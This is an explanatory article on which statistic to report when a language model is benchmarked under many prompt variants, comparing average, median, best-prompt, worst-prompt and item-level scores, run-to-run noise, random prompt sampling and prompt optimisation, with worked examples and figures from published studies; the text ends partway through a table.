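# Mean, best-case, worst-case or percentile: which score to report when a language model is tested with many prompts

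## How one model gets many scores, and the ways to summarise them

A benchmark for language models is a set of test questions, called *items*, with known answers. A model's score is usually the share of items it answers correctly. The model receives each item as text, and evaluators have to write the words around it, such as an instruction, labels for the answer options and perhaps a line on how to format the reply. They usually write these words once, as a *prompt template*, which is a fixed instruction with a slot for the item, and use it for the whole benchmark.

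A task doesn't determine which prompt template to use. To test whether a model can avoid a given letter, for example, an evaluator can ask for a word that "excludes", "omits" or "lacks" the letter, and the correct answers are the same. Such interchangeable wordings and formats are called *prompt variants*. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had a language model rewrite the instructions of 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept about 240 valid templates per task on one benchmark and 175 on another. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the wording fixed and changed only formatting, such as capital letters, the punctuation between a label and its text, and the numbering of options, which gave them 320 formats on which to run GPT-3.5.

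Changing "excludes" to "lacks" would make little difference to a human test-taker, but on the letter task it raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 0.19 to 0.81. The same edit lowered the accuracy of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 0.54 to 0.12. An evaluator could not have fixed the problem by writing a better instruction, because the wording that raised one model's score greatly lowered the other's.

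Flan-T5 dates from 2022, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) edited the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning. The most harmful word-level edit (typos, stray spaces and the like) lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points on average, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a much smaller effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. Scores on open-ended tasks can vary more. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how novel a model's inventions are, includes a test that words one request about life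 on another planet in six ways and collects ten responses to each wording. Mistral Large 4's mean score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across the six wordings, though with so few responses to each, some of that gap may be due to chance.

Part of the variation comes from the grading rather than the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran Gemma-2 on a science benchmark under 12 templates. When they scored the model by which answer option it rated most probable, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model read the replies and judged whether they matched the right answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact. That seems right for those templates and that grader, but their own human check still found some sensitivity. Across samples from six benchmarks,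 people grading the answers gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of items. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

### The score matrix

To see what there is to summarise, put all of one model's results in a table with one row per template and one column per item. This table is the *score matrix*. In the notation of Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, there are $I$ templates and $J$ items, and the cell $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the model answers item $j$ correctly under template $i$ and 0 if it does not. The score of a template is the average of its row:

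$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}$$

An ordinary benchmark tests a model with one prompt, which fills one row of the matrix and gives a single score $S_i$. An evaluator who runs all $I$ prompts gets $I$ scores for the same model on the same items, and has to decide what to report.

Most of the candidates are familiar. *Average performance* (AvgP) is the mean of the template scores, *maximum performance* (MaxP) is the score of the best single template, and *minimum performance* (MinP) is the score of the worst. The *spread*, in the definition of Sclar and colleagues, is the gap between best and worst. Percentiles need slightly more care. Let $F(x)$ be the share of templates that score $x$ or less. The *percentile score* at level $p$ is then

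$$Q(p) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge p\}$$

or in words, the lowest score such that at least a share $p$ of the templates do no better. The median is $Q(0.5)$.

Suppose we test three invented models with five templates. Model A scores 0.90, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.40. Model B scores 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66. Model C scores 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.30.

| Statistic | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
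| AvgP | $\frac{1}{I}\sum_i S_i$ | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.724 |
| Median | $Q(0.5)$ | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| MaxP | $\max_i S_i$ | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| MinP | $\min_i S_i$ | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Spread | MaxP − MinP | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

Model A has the highest maximum score, C has the highest mean and median, and B has the highest minimum. The example contains no errors or noise, so these differences between the models are real. Which model is best depends on what the score is for.

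C ranks first by both mean and median. Its mean of 0.724 is not close to any single template's score, because four templates score 0.80 or above and one scores 0.30. Its median of 0.83 would not change even if the bad template scored zero. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether anyone will use the bad template.

Spread does not measure quality. B has the smallest spread here and is a decent model, but a model that failed every item under every template would have a spread of zero. Spread therefore has to be reported with another number, and for this reason Sclar and colleagues propose reporting the whole interval from minimum to maximum.

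Percentiles show where each model leads. B leads at the 20th percentile and below, C leads above the 20th and up to the 80th, and A leads above the 80th. With only five templates, however, the 5th percentile equals the minimum, because each template is a fifth of the total. On the definition above, the two can differ only when there are more than 20 templates. Polo and colleagues used 100 templates on MMLU, so the 5th percentile there is the fifth-lowest score.

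The example lists each model's scores in descending order, so it does not show that the template on which A reaches 0.90 may well be the one on which C gets 0.30. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model correlates only weakly with its performance on another, and in the Flan-T5 example a single word moves the scores of two closely related models in opposite directions. AvgP compares models on the same set of prompts, whereas MaxP generally compares them on different prompts, using the best one for each model, which can be entirely fair.

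### Averaging over items first, or over prompts first

All the statistics so far average each row of the score matrix and then compare the rows. Another approach is to take the worst or best result in each column, which holds one item's results over all the prompts, and then average over items. The order doesn't affect the mean, because adding up all the cells gives the same total either way, but it can greatly change the worst-case and best-case scores.

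Suppose four prompts each miss one of four items, and each misses a different one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Template score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Every template scores 0.75, so AvgP, MaxP and MinP are all 0.75 and the spread is zero. By the row-wise statistics this model is perfectly insensitive to wording. Yet there is no item that it gets right under all four prompts, so its *item-level worst case* is 0, and no item that it gets wrong under all four, so its *item-level best case* is 1. In symbols the item-level figures are

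$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \min_i Y_{ij} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \max_i Y_{ij}$$

and they always lie outside the template-level ones:

$$\text{item-level worst} \le \text{MinP} \le \text{AvgP} \le \text{MaxP} \le \text{item-level best}$$

The minimum of a column is never higher than any cell in it, so the average of the column minima cannot exceed the average of any row. Likewise, in the best case, the average of the column maxima cannot be lower than the average of any row.

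MaxP is the score a developer gets by choosing the best template and using it for every item. The item-level best case counts the items the model answers correctly under at least one wording. No fixed prompt yields this score, because it requires using the answer key to pick the most favourable wording for each question. MinP is the score a developer gets by using the worst template for every item, while the item-level worst case counts only the items the model answers correctly under every wording in the set.

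Milder versions of the four-by-four pattern appear in real data. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy typically moved by only 0 to 5 points, even though up to 23% of questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, because the changes largely cancelled out in the average. A later paper from the same group, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), measured the share of items that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under others. This share equals the gap between the item-level best and worst cases. For the median model, it was 55% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 37% on MMLU, and 20% to 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and one tool-use benchmark.

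Some benchmarks can only be summarised column-wise. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, pointed out that people who use a chatbot do not split their request into a standing instruction and an input. They wrote eleven wordings of each whole query, so no template is shared across queries, and MaxP and MinP are undefined. Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model, had a worst performance of 9.4, an average of 29.2 and a best of 54.9, where the score is the estimated percentage chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo's answer. The 54.9 comes from choosing the best wording separately for each query, so it should not be read as the score of a good prompt.

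These scores are easy to confuse because papers name them inconsistently. "Worst" and "best" in Cao and colleagues are item-level. In *Brittlebench*, the worst-case and best-case accuracies are those of whole perturbed benchmarks, so they are template-level. The two Faghih papers also use item-level scores, but one calls them "reliable" and "maximum" capability and the other calls them "reliable" and "latent" share. It is therefore unsafe to compare worst-case scores from different papers without checking whether each is item-level or template-level.

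### Different prompts and repeated runs

A cell of the score matrix can also change when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt correctly one time and wrongly the next. A setting called *temperature* controls the degree of randomness. Setting it to zero makes the model take the most probable word at every step, but this does not fully remove the variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's runs on an identical prompt at temperature zero gave a distinct output, against 57% when the input varied. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 9% and 27%. These figures count any difference in the text, so many of the differing outputs may have been equally correct. Messing adds that a single deterministic answer can hide how uncertain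 the model was, because the model takes the most probable word even if another was nearly as probable.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the standard way to separate such effects. Write $A(x,\varepsilon)$ for model A's result on item $x$ in a run with random seed $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

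The first term is variation between items, since some are harder than others. The second is variation between answers to the same item, which Wang calls prediction noise. Wang counts the choice of prompt format as one possible source of this noise. This is reasonable for testing whether two models differ by more than chance, but it merges the effect of the prompt with run-to-run noise. Romanou and colleagues use the same algebra with prompt edits in place of random seeds. They ran each prompt only once, and they say their figure for prompt sensitivity is an upper bound because it includes some run-to-run noise. Messing's model has separate terms for items, prompt variants, the interaction between them, and repeated calls with everything held the same.

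In the later of their two papers, Faghih and colleagues tested how much of the apparent effect of wording comes from rerunning the model. They gave four models seven wordings of each question from three benchmarks, with five runs per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Wording therefore has an effect of its own, but a study with one run per prompt would have attributed the 6.6% to wording too.

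The danger is greatest for the extremes. Suppose that model B is completely indifferent to wording and has a 0.70 chance of getting any item right on any run. On a benchmark of 100 items, the standard deviation of a template's score is

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 0.046$$

and five such scores would typically span about 0.11. B's observed spread of 0.08 is thus no evidence that it responds to wording at all. A's spread of 0.50 could not plausibly arise this way.

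The problem is worse at the item level. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of success on every item, again whatever the wording, and we run it once with each of five prompts. It will get all five right on $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ of the items, so its item-level worst-case score is about 0.59 even though its average is 0.90.

Running each prompt several times and averaging within each cell before taking any maximum or minimum helps with this. Repeats matter for someone who wants to report a worst prompt and attribute its low score to the prompt, but they are a poor use of money if only the mean is of interest. Messing compared ways of dividing a fixed budget on MMLU and found that making every call three times left an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the calls for new items first and then new prompts.

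### Which claim, and for whom

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that different uses of a model call for different statistics. They recommended MaxP for developers who build one application around one fixed template, AvgP for those who present a new model to the public, and the Combined Performance Score, which blends the two, for those choosing a model for a platform with many tasks. Polo and colleagues preferred percentiles, treating the 95th as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as the score a user unskilled at writing prompts might get. Cao and colleagues wanted to report the score on the worst wording of each query, as a lower bound on the model's performance.

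The recommended statistics measure different things. Each is used to support a claim about a particular person in a particular situation, and that claim can be false even when the number is accurate. In the example, model A's best score of 0.90 shows what A can do with the right template. A company that has found that template and controls every prompt can rely on this score. It doesn't help a member of the public who types a request into a box, because four of A's five templates score 0.62 or less. For each statistic, we need to know which claim it supports, who can rely on that claim, and what else must be true about the prompts for them to do so.

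## The case for the average: what a typical user gets

Most people who use a language model have not searched for a good prompt. They type whatever comes to mind, and a company publishing a benchmark score cannot know what that will be. If each of the $I$ templates is equally likely to be the one a person uses, that person's expected score is

$$\mathrm{E}[S] = \sum_{i=1}^{I} \frac{1}{I}\, S_i$$

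which is AvgP. The argument holds whatever the distribution of scores looks like. The mean also predicts totals. Suppose 500 people use model C from the worked example, 100 of them with each template, and each person asks 100 questions. Between them they will get 0.724 × 50,000 = 36,200 correct answers.

An evaluator who cannot afford to run every template can draw $n$ of them at random and average their scores $X_1, \dots, X_n$. Each draw has the same expected value, so

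$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} X_k\Big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{E}[X_k] = \text{AvgP}$$

for any $n$. A laboratory that tests with 5 prompts and another that tests with 100 from the same pool are therefore estimating the same quantity, though the first does so with more error. MaxP lacks this property, because the best score found tends to rise as an evaluator tries more prompts.

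### Mean or median

The median lacks it too. Model C's scores are 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.30. Averaging over every possible choice of one, three or five templates gives these expected values:

| Templates drawn | Expected mean | Expected median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.724 |
| 3 | 0.724 | 0.824 |
| 5 | 0.724 | 0.830 |

The median of one draw is that template's score, which is 0.30 a fifth of the time, but the median of three draws can never be 0.30.

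The bad template lowers C's mean by 0.106 and its median by only 0.005. If a "typical" user is the person in the middle, the median describes them better, since four users in five get 0.80 or more and nobody gets 0.724. But using the median to predict the 500 users' total gives 41,500 correct answers, which is 5,300 too many, because the median doesn't reflect how low the fifth group's scores are. The median is safer when a low score comes from a measurement fault, such as a template that leads to replies the grading program can't read. If real people will use the bad template, their failures should count, which favors the mean.

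### Why developers should publish it

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that developers routinely report AvgP when they present a new model, because it measures how robust the model is to paraphrase and reduces the effect of outliers. With 240 templates, each one contributes only 1/240 of the score.

The benchmark's own prompt may well be the outlier. On LMENTRY, the set of simple word tasks that includes the letter task, Mizrahi and colleagues compared each model's score on the original instructions with its average over all the paraphrases. Alpaca-13B, a 2023 model, scored more than one standard deviation higher on the originals in 7 of 10 tasks. Across four OpenAI models of the time, scores on the original instructions were above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases, and for one of the four, davinci, they were 21 points higher on average. The score on the best prompt can be even more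 misleading. Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for first place on the rhyming task with a MaxP of 0.74, but its AvgP was 0.17.

A larger study of somewhat newer models points the same way. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, took about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each. They ran 34 models on all the versions, then built 1,000 simulated tests per model by picking one wording of each question at random. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original questions than on the simulated tests, and only one did worse. They suspect that models had seen some of the older benchmarks in training. That is plausible, but the evidence they give for it, a trend across six benchmarks by release date, is not statistically significant, and clumsy paraphrases could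 also have lowered the scores. Either way, a user who doesn't happen to write like the benchmark should expect something closer to the average. The order of the models barely changed: on every benchmark, the ranking by original score and the ranking by median simulated score had a Kendall's tau above 0.9. (Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, and 1 means they are identical.)

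### Drawing prompts at random

AvgP is the mean of all the cells in the score matrix, so an evaluator can estimate it without filling in the whole matrix. To test the OpenAI models cheaply, Mizrahi and colleagues picked a random paraphrase for each item, scored all the items, and repeated this 20 times. That takes 20 passes through the items instead of the 175 or more needed for the full matrix. The shortcut doesn't work for MaxP or the median template score, because no template runs on the whole benchmark.

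*SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) tests models on randomly drawn prompts. Its tasks require reading several documents at once, such as summarising news coverage of an event. The justification for random draws comes from the philosopher Edouard Machery, who argues that experimenters should randomly resample any factor they believe to be irrelevant to the outcome. A benchmark is meant to compare features of models, such as their architecture, rather than wordings of the instruction, and nobody has a principled reason to prefer one wording to another. Each run therefore randomly draws the wording of the instruction (from 20 paraphrases), the order of the documents, the worked examples in the prompt, the order of those examples, and the test items. Every model is tested on the same ten draws, and *SEAM* reports the mean score with a standard deviation.

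On a task of linking mentions of the same event across news articles, Llama 3-70B averaged 22.3 ± 3.4 over ten draws and Llama 3-8B averaged 21.9 ± 1.9. Dividing these standard deviations by $\sqrt{10}$ gives standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.6. The gap of 0.4 between the means is smaller than either, so we can't tell from ten draws which model is better. The standard deviations reflect more than prompt sensitivity, because the items also changed from draw to draw and the models ran at a temperature of 0.8.

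Ten was a choice made in advance. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, proposed a way to work out how many draws are enough. They imagine the set of all meaning-preserving versions of a benchmark's prompts, treat every version as equally likely, and define two targets: the model's mean score over this set and the variance of its scores. A sample of $n$ versions is reliable if, for both targets,

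$$P\big(|\text{sample value} - \text{true value}| > \epsilon\big) < \delta$$

They suggest $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so that the estimate is within one percentage point at least 90% of the time.

Nobody can compute the true mean and variance, because there are too many paraphrases to list. In this recipe, the evaluator instead runs one reference model on $N = 100$ random versions and treats the resulting mean and variance as the true ones. For each $n$ from 1 to 100, the evaluator takes subsets of size $n$ and records how far each subset's mean and variance are from those of all 100 versions. The required number, $n^*$, is the smallest $n$ at which the 95th percentile of these errors is no more than 0.01. The evaluator then draws $n^*$ versions and runs every model on them.

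Lior and colleagues applied this to five models on three benchmarks, with Llama-3.3-70B as the reference. They found that the number of draws needed differed by benchmark and by model. Their published variances give a sense of how much. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the variance was 0.0010 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.0003 for Grok-3 and 0.0051 for DeepSeek-V3. By the usual normal approximation, the mean of $n$ independent draws is within 0.01 of the truth 95% of the time when

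$$n \ge \frac{1.96^2 \times \text{variance}}{0.01^2}$$

This comes to about 38 draws for Llama, 12 for Grok and 196 for DeepSeek. So a number of draws that is enough for the reference model can be far too small for another model in the same comparison. The recipe can't reveal this, because with $N = 100$ it never returns more than 100.

The guarantee on the variance is also weaker than it looks. None of the fifteen reported variances is above 0.0051, so an estimate of zero would always be within the tolerance of 0.01. In practice, the mean therefore determines $n^*$, and a dependable estimate of the variance would need a much smaller tolerance.

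The experiments had a moderate cost of $420 for the reference model and $60 to $100 for each of the other four. A smaller model may work as the reference, since Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many draws as the 70B Llama model, which made its number of draws a safe upper bound for the larger model.

### Objections

AvgP, the mean over prompts, is the expected score across users. That makes it the right score for a company that will serve all of them, or for a newcomer who doesn't yet know which wordings the model handles badly. It doesn't predict the score for a particular person, because people have habits of phrasing. Someone whose habit matches C's worst template will keep getting 0.30, whatever the published mean. A user who knows their own habits is better off testing the model on their own prompts than relying on AvgP.

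A user's risk of a low score does depend, though, on whether they stick to one template. If every user of model C took a new random template for each question, nearly all of them would end up close to the mean of 0.72. If each user always keeps the same template, four in five get at least 0.80 and the other one in five get 0.30. Reporting the standard deviation across templates beside the mean gives some warning of this risk. It is 0.21 for model C and 0.03 for model B.

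A harder problem is where the prompts come from. The expected score of a real user is a weighted average,

$$\sum_{i} w_i S_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of users who write like template $i$. AvgP sets every weight to $1/I$. If only 1% of people use C's bad template, and the rest divide evenly among the other four, their expected score is about 0.82. If half of them use it, the figure is 0.565. Lior and colleagues treat all variants as equally likely on the grounds that they preserve meaning, but that doesn't follow, since two phrasings can mean the same thing while one is a hundred times more common. They do allow for other weights in principle.

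In practice, language models write most of the prompts. *State of What Art?* used GPT-3.5-Turbo for this. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis that follows the ReliableEval approach, gave each model 2,131 prompts, and Qwen3 14B wrote all but three of them. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that their machine paraphrases may not cover the full range of wording real users choose, and they plan to try paraphrases written by users.

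Mizrahi and colleagues offer two partial replies. They repeated their analysis on 14 tasks, each with 7 to 12 instructions that other researchers had written by hand. The ranking of the models still depended on the instruction, so prompt sensitivity is not limited to machine paraphrases. They also compared model rankings before and after removing faulty paraphrases, which made up about 10% of the total on one benchmark and 16% on another. For AvgP, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.98 on both benchmarks, leaving out one task with a suspected grading error. This is good evidence that AvgP ranks models well even when some prompts are bad, but it doesn't show that users will get the AvgP a developer publishes. Testing that would require collecting prompts from users and weighting the templates by how often people write that way.

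The remaining objection is that changes in individual answers can cancel out in the average, as they did in *Same Question, Different Answers*. In that study, Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each question. To rule out bad paraphrases, they discarded any rewrite that shared 80% or more of its words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for identical meaning. People then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, had exactly the same meaning. All 13 models ran at temperature zero. The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its most common result over all the wordings.

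The highest mismatch rate, 23.3%, came from Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model, on a set of competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 58.9% on the original wording to 54.3% by majority vote, so about 14% of the questions went from right to wrong and about 9% from wrong to right. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on the same problems was 4.9%.

Some of the other high mismatch rates matter less than they seem to, because on the two factual benchmarks the rate also counts changes between a wrong answer and no attempt at an answer. These changes don't affect accuracy. Qwen-3 1.7B had a rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but it answered only about 1% of the questions correctly on either measure, so nearly all of its mismatches must have been of this kind.

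Lunardi and colleagues instead measured how often a model chose more than one answer option across the six wordings of a question. Averaged over the 34 models, this happened on 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Some of these changes were from one wrong option to another. The average also includes half a dozen models that scored close to chance, with almost identical results, as they would if they picked the same option every time. A model that does this never changes its answer, which lowers the average, so the figure is probably higher among models that were really answering the questions.

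AvgP does not show any of this, but the expected-score argument still holds. Suppose one model always gets the same 75 questions out of 100 right, and another has a 75% chance of getting each question right, depending on the wording. Someone who asks each question once, in a randomly chosen wording, can expect 75 correct answers from either. The difference matters to a pharmacist who asks about the same drug interaction every week in slightly different words. After checking one answer, the pharmacist knows whether to trust the first model's next answer, but not the second's. The pharmacist would need an item-level score to find that out before choosing between them.

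## The case for the best prompt: developers who tune before they deploy

Many people use a language model through a prompt that someone else wrote. When a customer types a complaint into a shop's website, for example, the shop's software inserts it into a template that a developer wrote beforehand. Every complaint goes into the same template. If the developer tried forty templates and kept the best, the other thirty-nine don't affect customers, so an average score over all forty wouldn't measure the performance of the product they use.

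Mizrahi and colleagues recommend MaxP for this situation. In the worked example, a company that chose model C for its high mean, and only then looked for a good template, would reach 0.85. Model A has the lowest mean but would have reached 0.90, or about 50 more correct answers over 1,000 queries. But developers should check the chosen prompt on a fresh sample, because a prompt picked for its high score on some items tends to do worse on others.

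### One prompt for all models, or one for each

Most leaderboards give every model the same prompt. If $S_M(p)$ is the score of model $M$ with prompt $p$, a leaderboard with a shared prompt $p_0$ ranks the model with the highest $S_M(p_0)$ first. The alternative is to search for a good prompt $p_M$ for each model and pick the model with the highest $S_M(p_M)$.

Comparing models on a shared prompt can give a different ranking from comparing them on their best prompts, even with only two wordings to choose from. On the letter task, Flan-T5-large beats Flan-T5-XL when both get a prompt containing "excludes". But XL does better with "lacks", and a developer who used the better wording for each model would find XL ahead by 0.81 to 0.54.

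The designers of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite from Stanford, chose simple, generic prompts shared across models because they wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations", a phrase quoted in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025). That goal is sensible for models that the public will talk to directly, but a company whose software supplies the prompt every time has no reason to mind if its model needs special wording.

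### How prompt optimisation works

If the candidate prompts are already listed, the search can be simple. To estimate MaxP for four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues ran all of a task's templates (roughly 175) on 10 items, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the remaining items. With 100 items, that takes 3,550 calls instead of 17,500.

*Prompt optimisation* usually goes further and writes new prompts. MIPROv2, one of the optimisers that Aali and colleagues tested, searches for an instruction and a set of solved examples to go with it. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, they gave it 6,725 training problems and 100 validation problems, and kept 1,000 test problems apart. The procedure runs as follows:

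1. The optimiser runs the model on training problems and keeps answers that score well. These become candidate examples.
2. A language model reads a summary of the dataset, the examples and the record of earlier attempts, and writes candidate instructions.
3. The optimiser combines an instruction with up to three examples and scores the resulting prompt on validation problems.
4. It updates a statistical estimate of which combinations score well, uses the estimate to choose the next combination, and repeats. Aali and colleagues allowed 13 trials.
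5. It returns the prompt with the best validation score.
6. The evaluator runs that prompt once on the test problems and reports the result.

The most expensive run cost less than $10. The prompts cost more to use because they added an average of 1,816 tokens (words or pieces of words) to every query.

A tuned prompt's test score is only informative if the optimiser has never seen the test items. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, checked this on a task of deciding whether a courtroom statement is hearsay. The starting prompt got 44 of 64 test items right. Tuning raised this to 47 when they hid the test items from the optimiser, and to 61 when they gave it those items as feedback.

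A tuned score can differ from MaxP, because an optimiser can find a prompt better than any on a fixed list of templates, or miss a good one on the list. The tuned score is more useful for a deployment decision, since it comes from a prompt the developer actually has.

### Does tuning change which model wins?

In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tested this on five anonymised models from 2024. They used three public benchmarks and five datasets from the business software of SAP, where most of the researchers work. For each model and dataset, GPT-4o criticised the model's answers and proposed revised instructions. A revision replaced the previous instruction only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation items.

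To compare the rankings before and after tuning, they used Kendall's tau. Take every pair of models, and let $P$ be the number of pairs that come in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ the number that come in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

Tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and is 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree. One of the SAP datasets, on which models answer customers' questions about company products, gave these scores (in percent):

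| Model | Shared prompt | Rank | Own tuned prompt | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 | 2 | 70.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 5 | 69.9 | 3 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 1 | 64.9 | 5 |
| 4 | 61.2 | 3 | 66.9 | 4 |
| 5 | 60.5 | 4 | 71.3 | 1 |

Five models make ten pairs. Three of them (1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 5) keep their order and seven reverse it, so tau is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.40. When models tie, the formula becomes

$$\tau_b = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

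where $T$ and $U$ count the pairs tied in only the first ranking and only the second. On GSM8K, two models tied before tuning, five pairs agreed and four disagreed, which gives $1/\sqrt{10 \times 9} \approx 0.11$.

Over the eight datasets, tau ranged from −0.40 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.23. A mean that low suggests that a ranking from a shared prompt is a poor guide to the ranking after tuning, but part of the disagreement must be noise. On GSM8K, all five models scored between 80.7% and 85.0% with the shared prompt, on 300 test problems. The standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, so their original order was partly luck and could have changed in a second run with the same prompt. The customer-question dataset had only 74 test items, and four of the five models scored within 2.4 points of each other before tuning.

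Some individual changes are too large for this explanation. On GSM8K, tuning raised model 4 from 81.3% to 93.0%, while model 1 fell from 83.3% to 82.0%. On a task of extracting data from delivery notes, model 2 rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In one example from that task, model 2 returned empty values with the original prompt but not with the tuned one. A company that tested only with the shared prompt would have rejected model 2 for a fault that a better prompt largely fixes.

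Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation once, so we can't tell how much the rankings would change on a second run. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of their datasets had only 56 examples, and they tested on all of them even though the optimiser had trained on most.

### Tuning, or just asking the model to think

Aali and colleagues tested six models, most of them released in 2025, on seven benchmarks. They compared HELM's standard prompt, which does not ask for reasoning, with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and with prompts from two optimisers that add to the step-by-step prompt. With the best method for each model, the average score was 6 percentage points higher than with HELM's prompt, and the models' rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

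The best method for each model was chosen by its test score, which inflates the gain, but not by much. The average gain is 6.1 points with this choice, and 6.0 points if the optimiser that only selects examples is used for every model.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the step-by-step request, though. It raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the two optimisers brought it only to 66.3%. The same is true of the rank changes that the paper highlights:

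| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Shared step-by-step prompt | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3 Mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 79.7 / 76.2 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3 Mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.2 | 35.3 / 34.7 |

In all three cases, the order had already reversed when both models got the same step-by-step prompt. o3 Mini reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, so HELM's prompt put the other five models at a disadvantage. These results are a good argument against HELM's prompt, but a weaker argument for giving each model its own prompt. The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, is a partial exception. On an instruction-following benchmark, it scored 65.4% without the step-by-step request, 75.3% with it and 78.8% with an optimised prompt.

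Optimisers can also lower scores. On MMLU-Pro, where MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with the optimised prompt and 64.7% with HELM's.

### What tuning fixes and what it breaks

A higher score after tuning doesn't mean that every item the model used to get right is still right. Mitra and Mahmud counted *recoveries*, where an item goes from wrong to right, and *regressions*, where it goes from right to wrong. The difference between the two counts determines the change in accuracy. Their sum, which they call *churn*, is the number of items whose result changed. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts over at most three rounds, and two smaller models answered the questions. Five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model show the range:

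| Task | Model | Test items | Recoveries | Regressions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details from requests | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +26.3 |
| Following format rules | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +23.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +2.0 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +2.0 |
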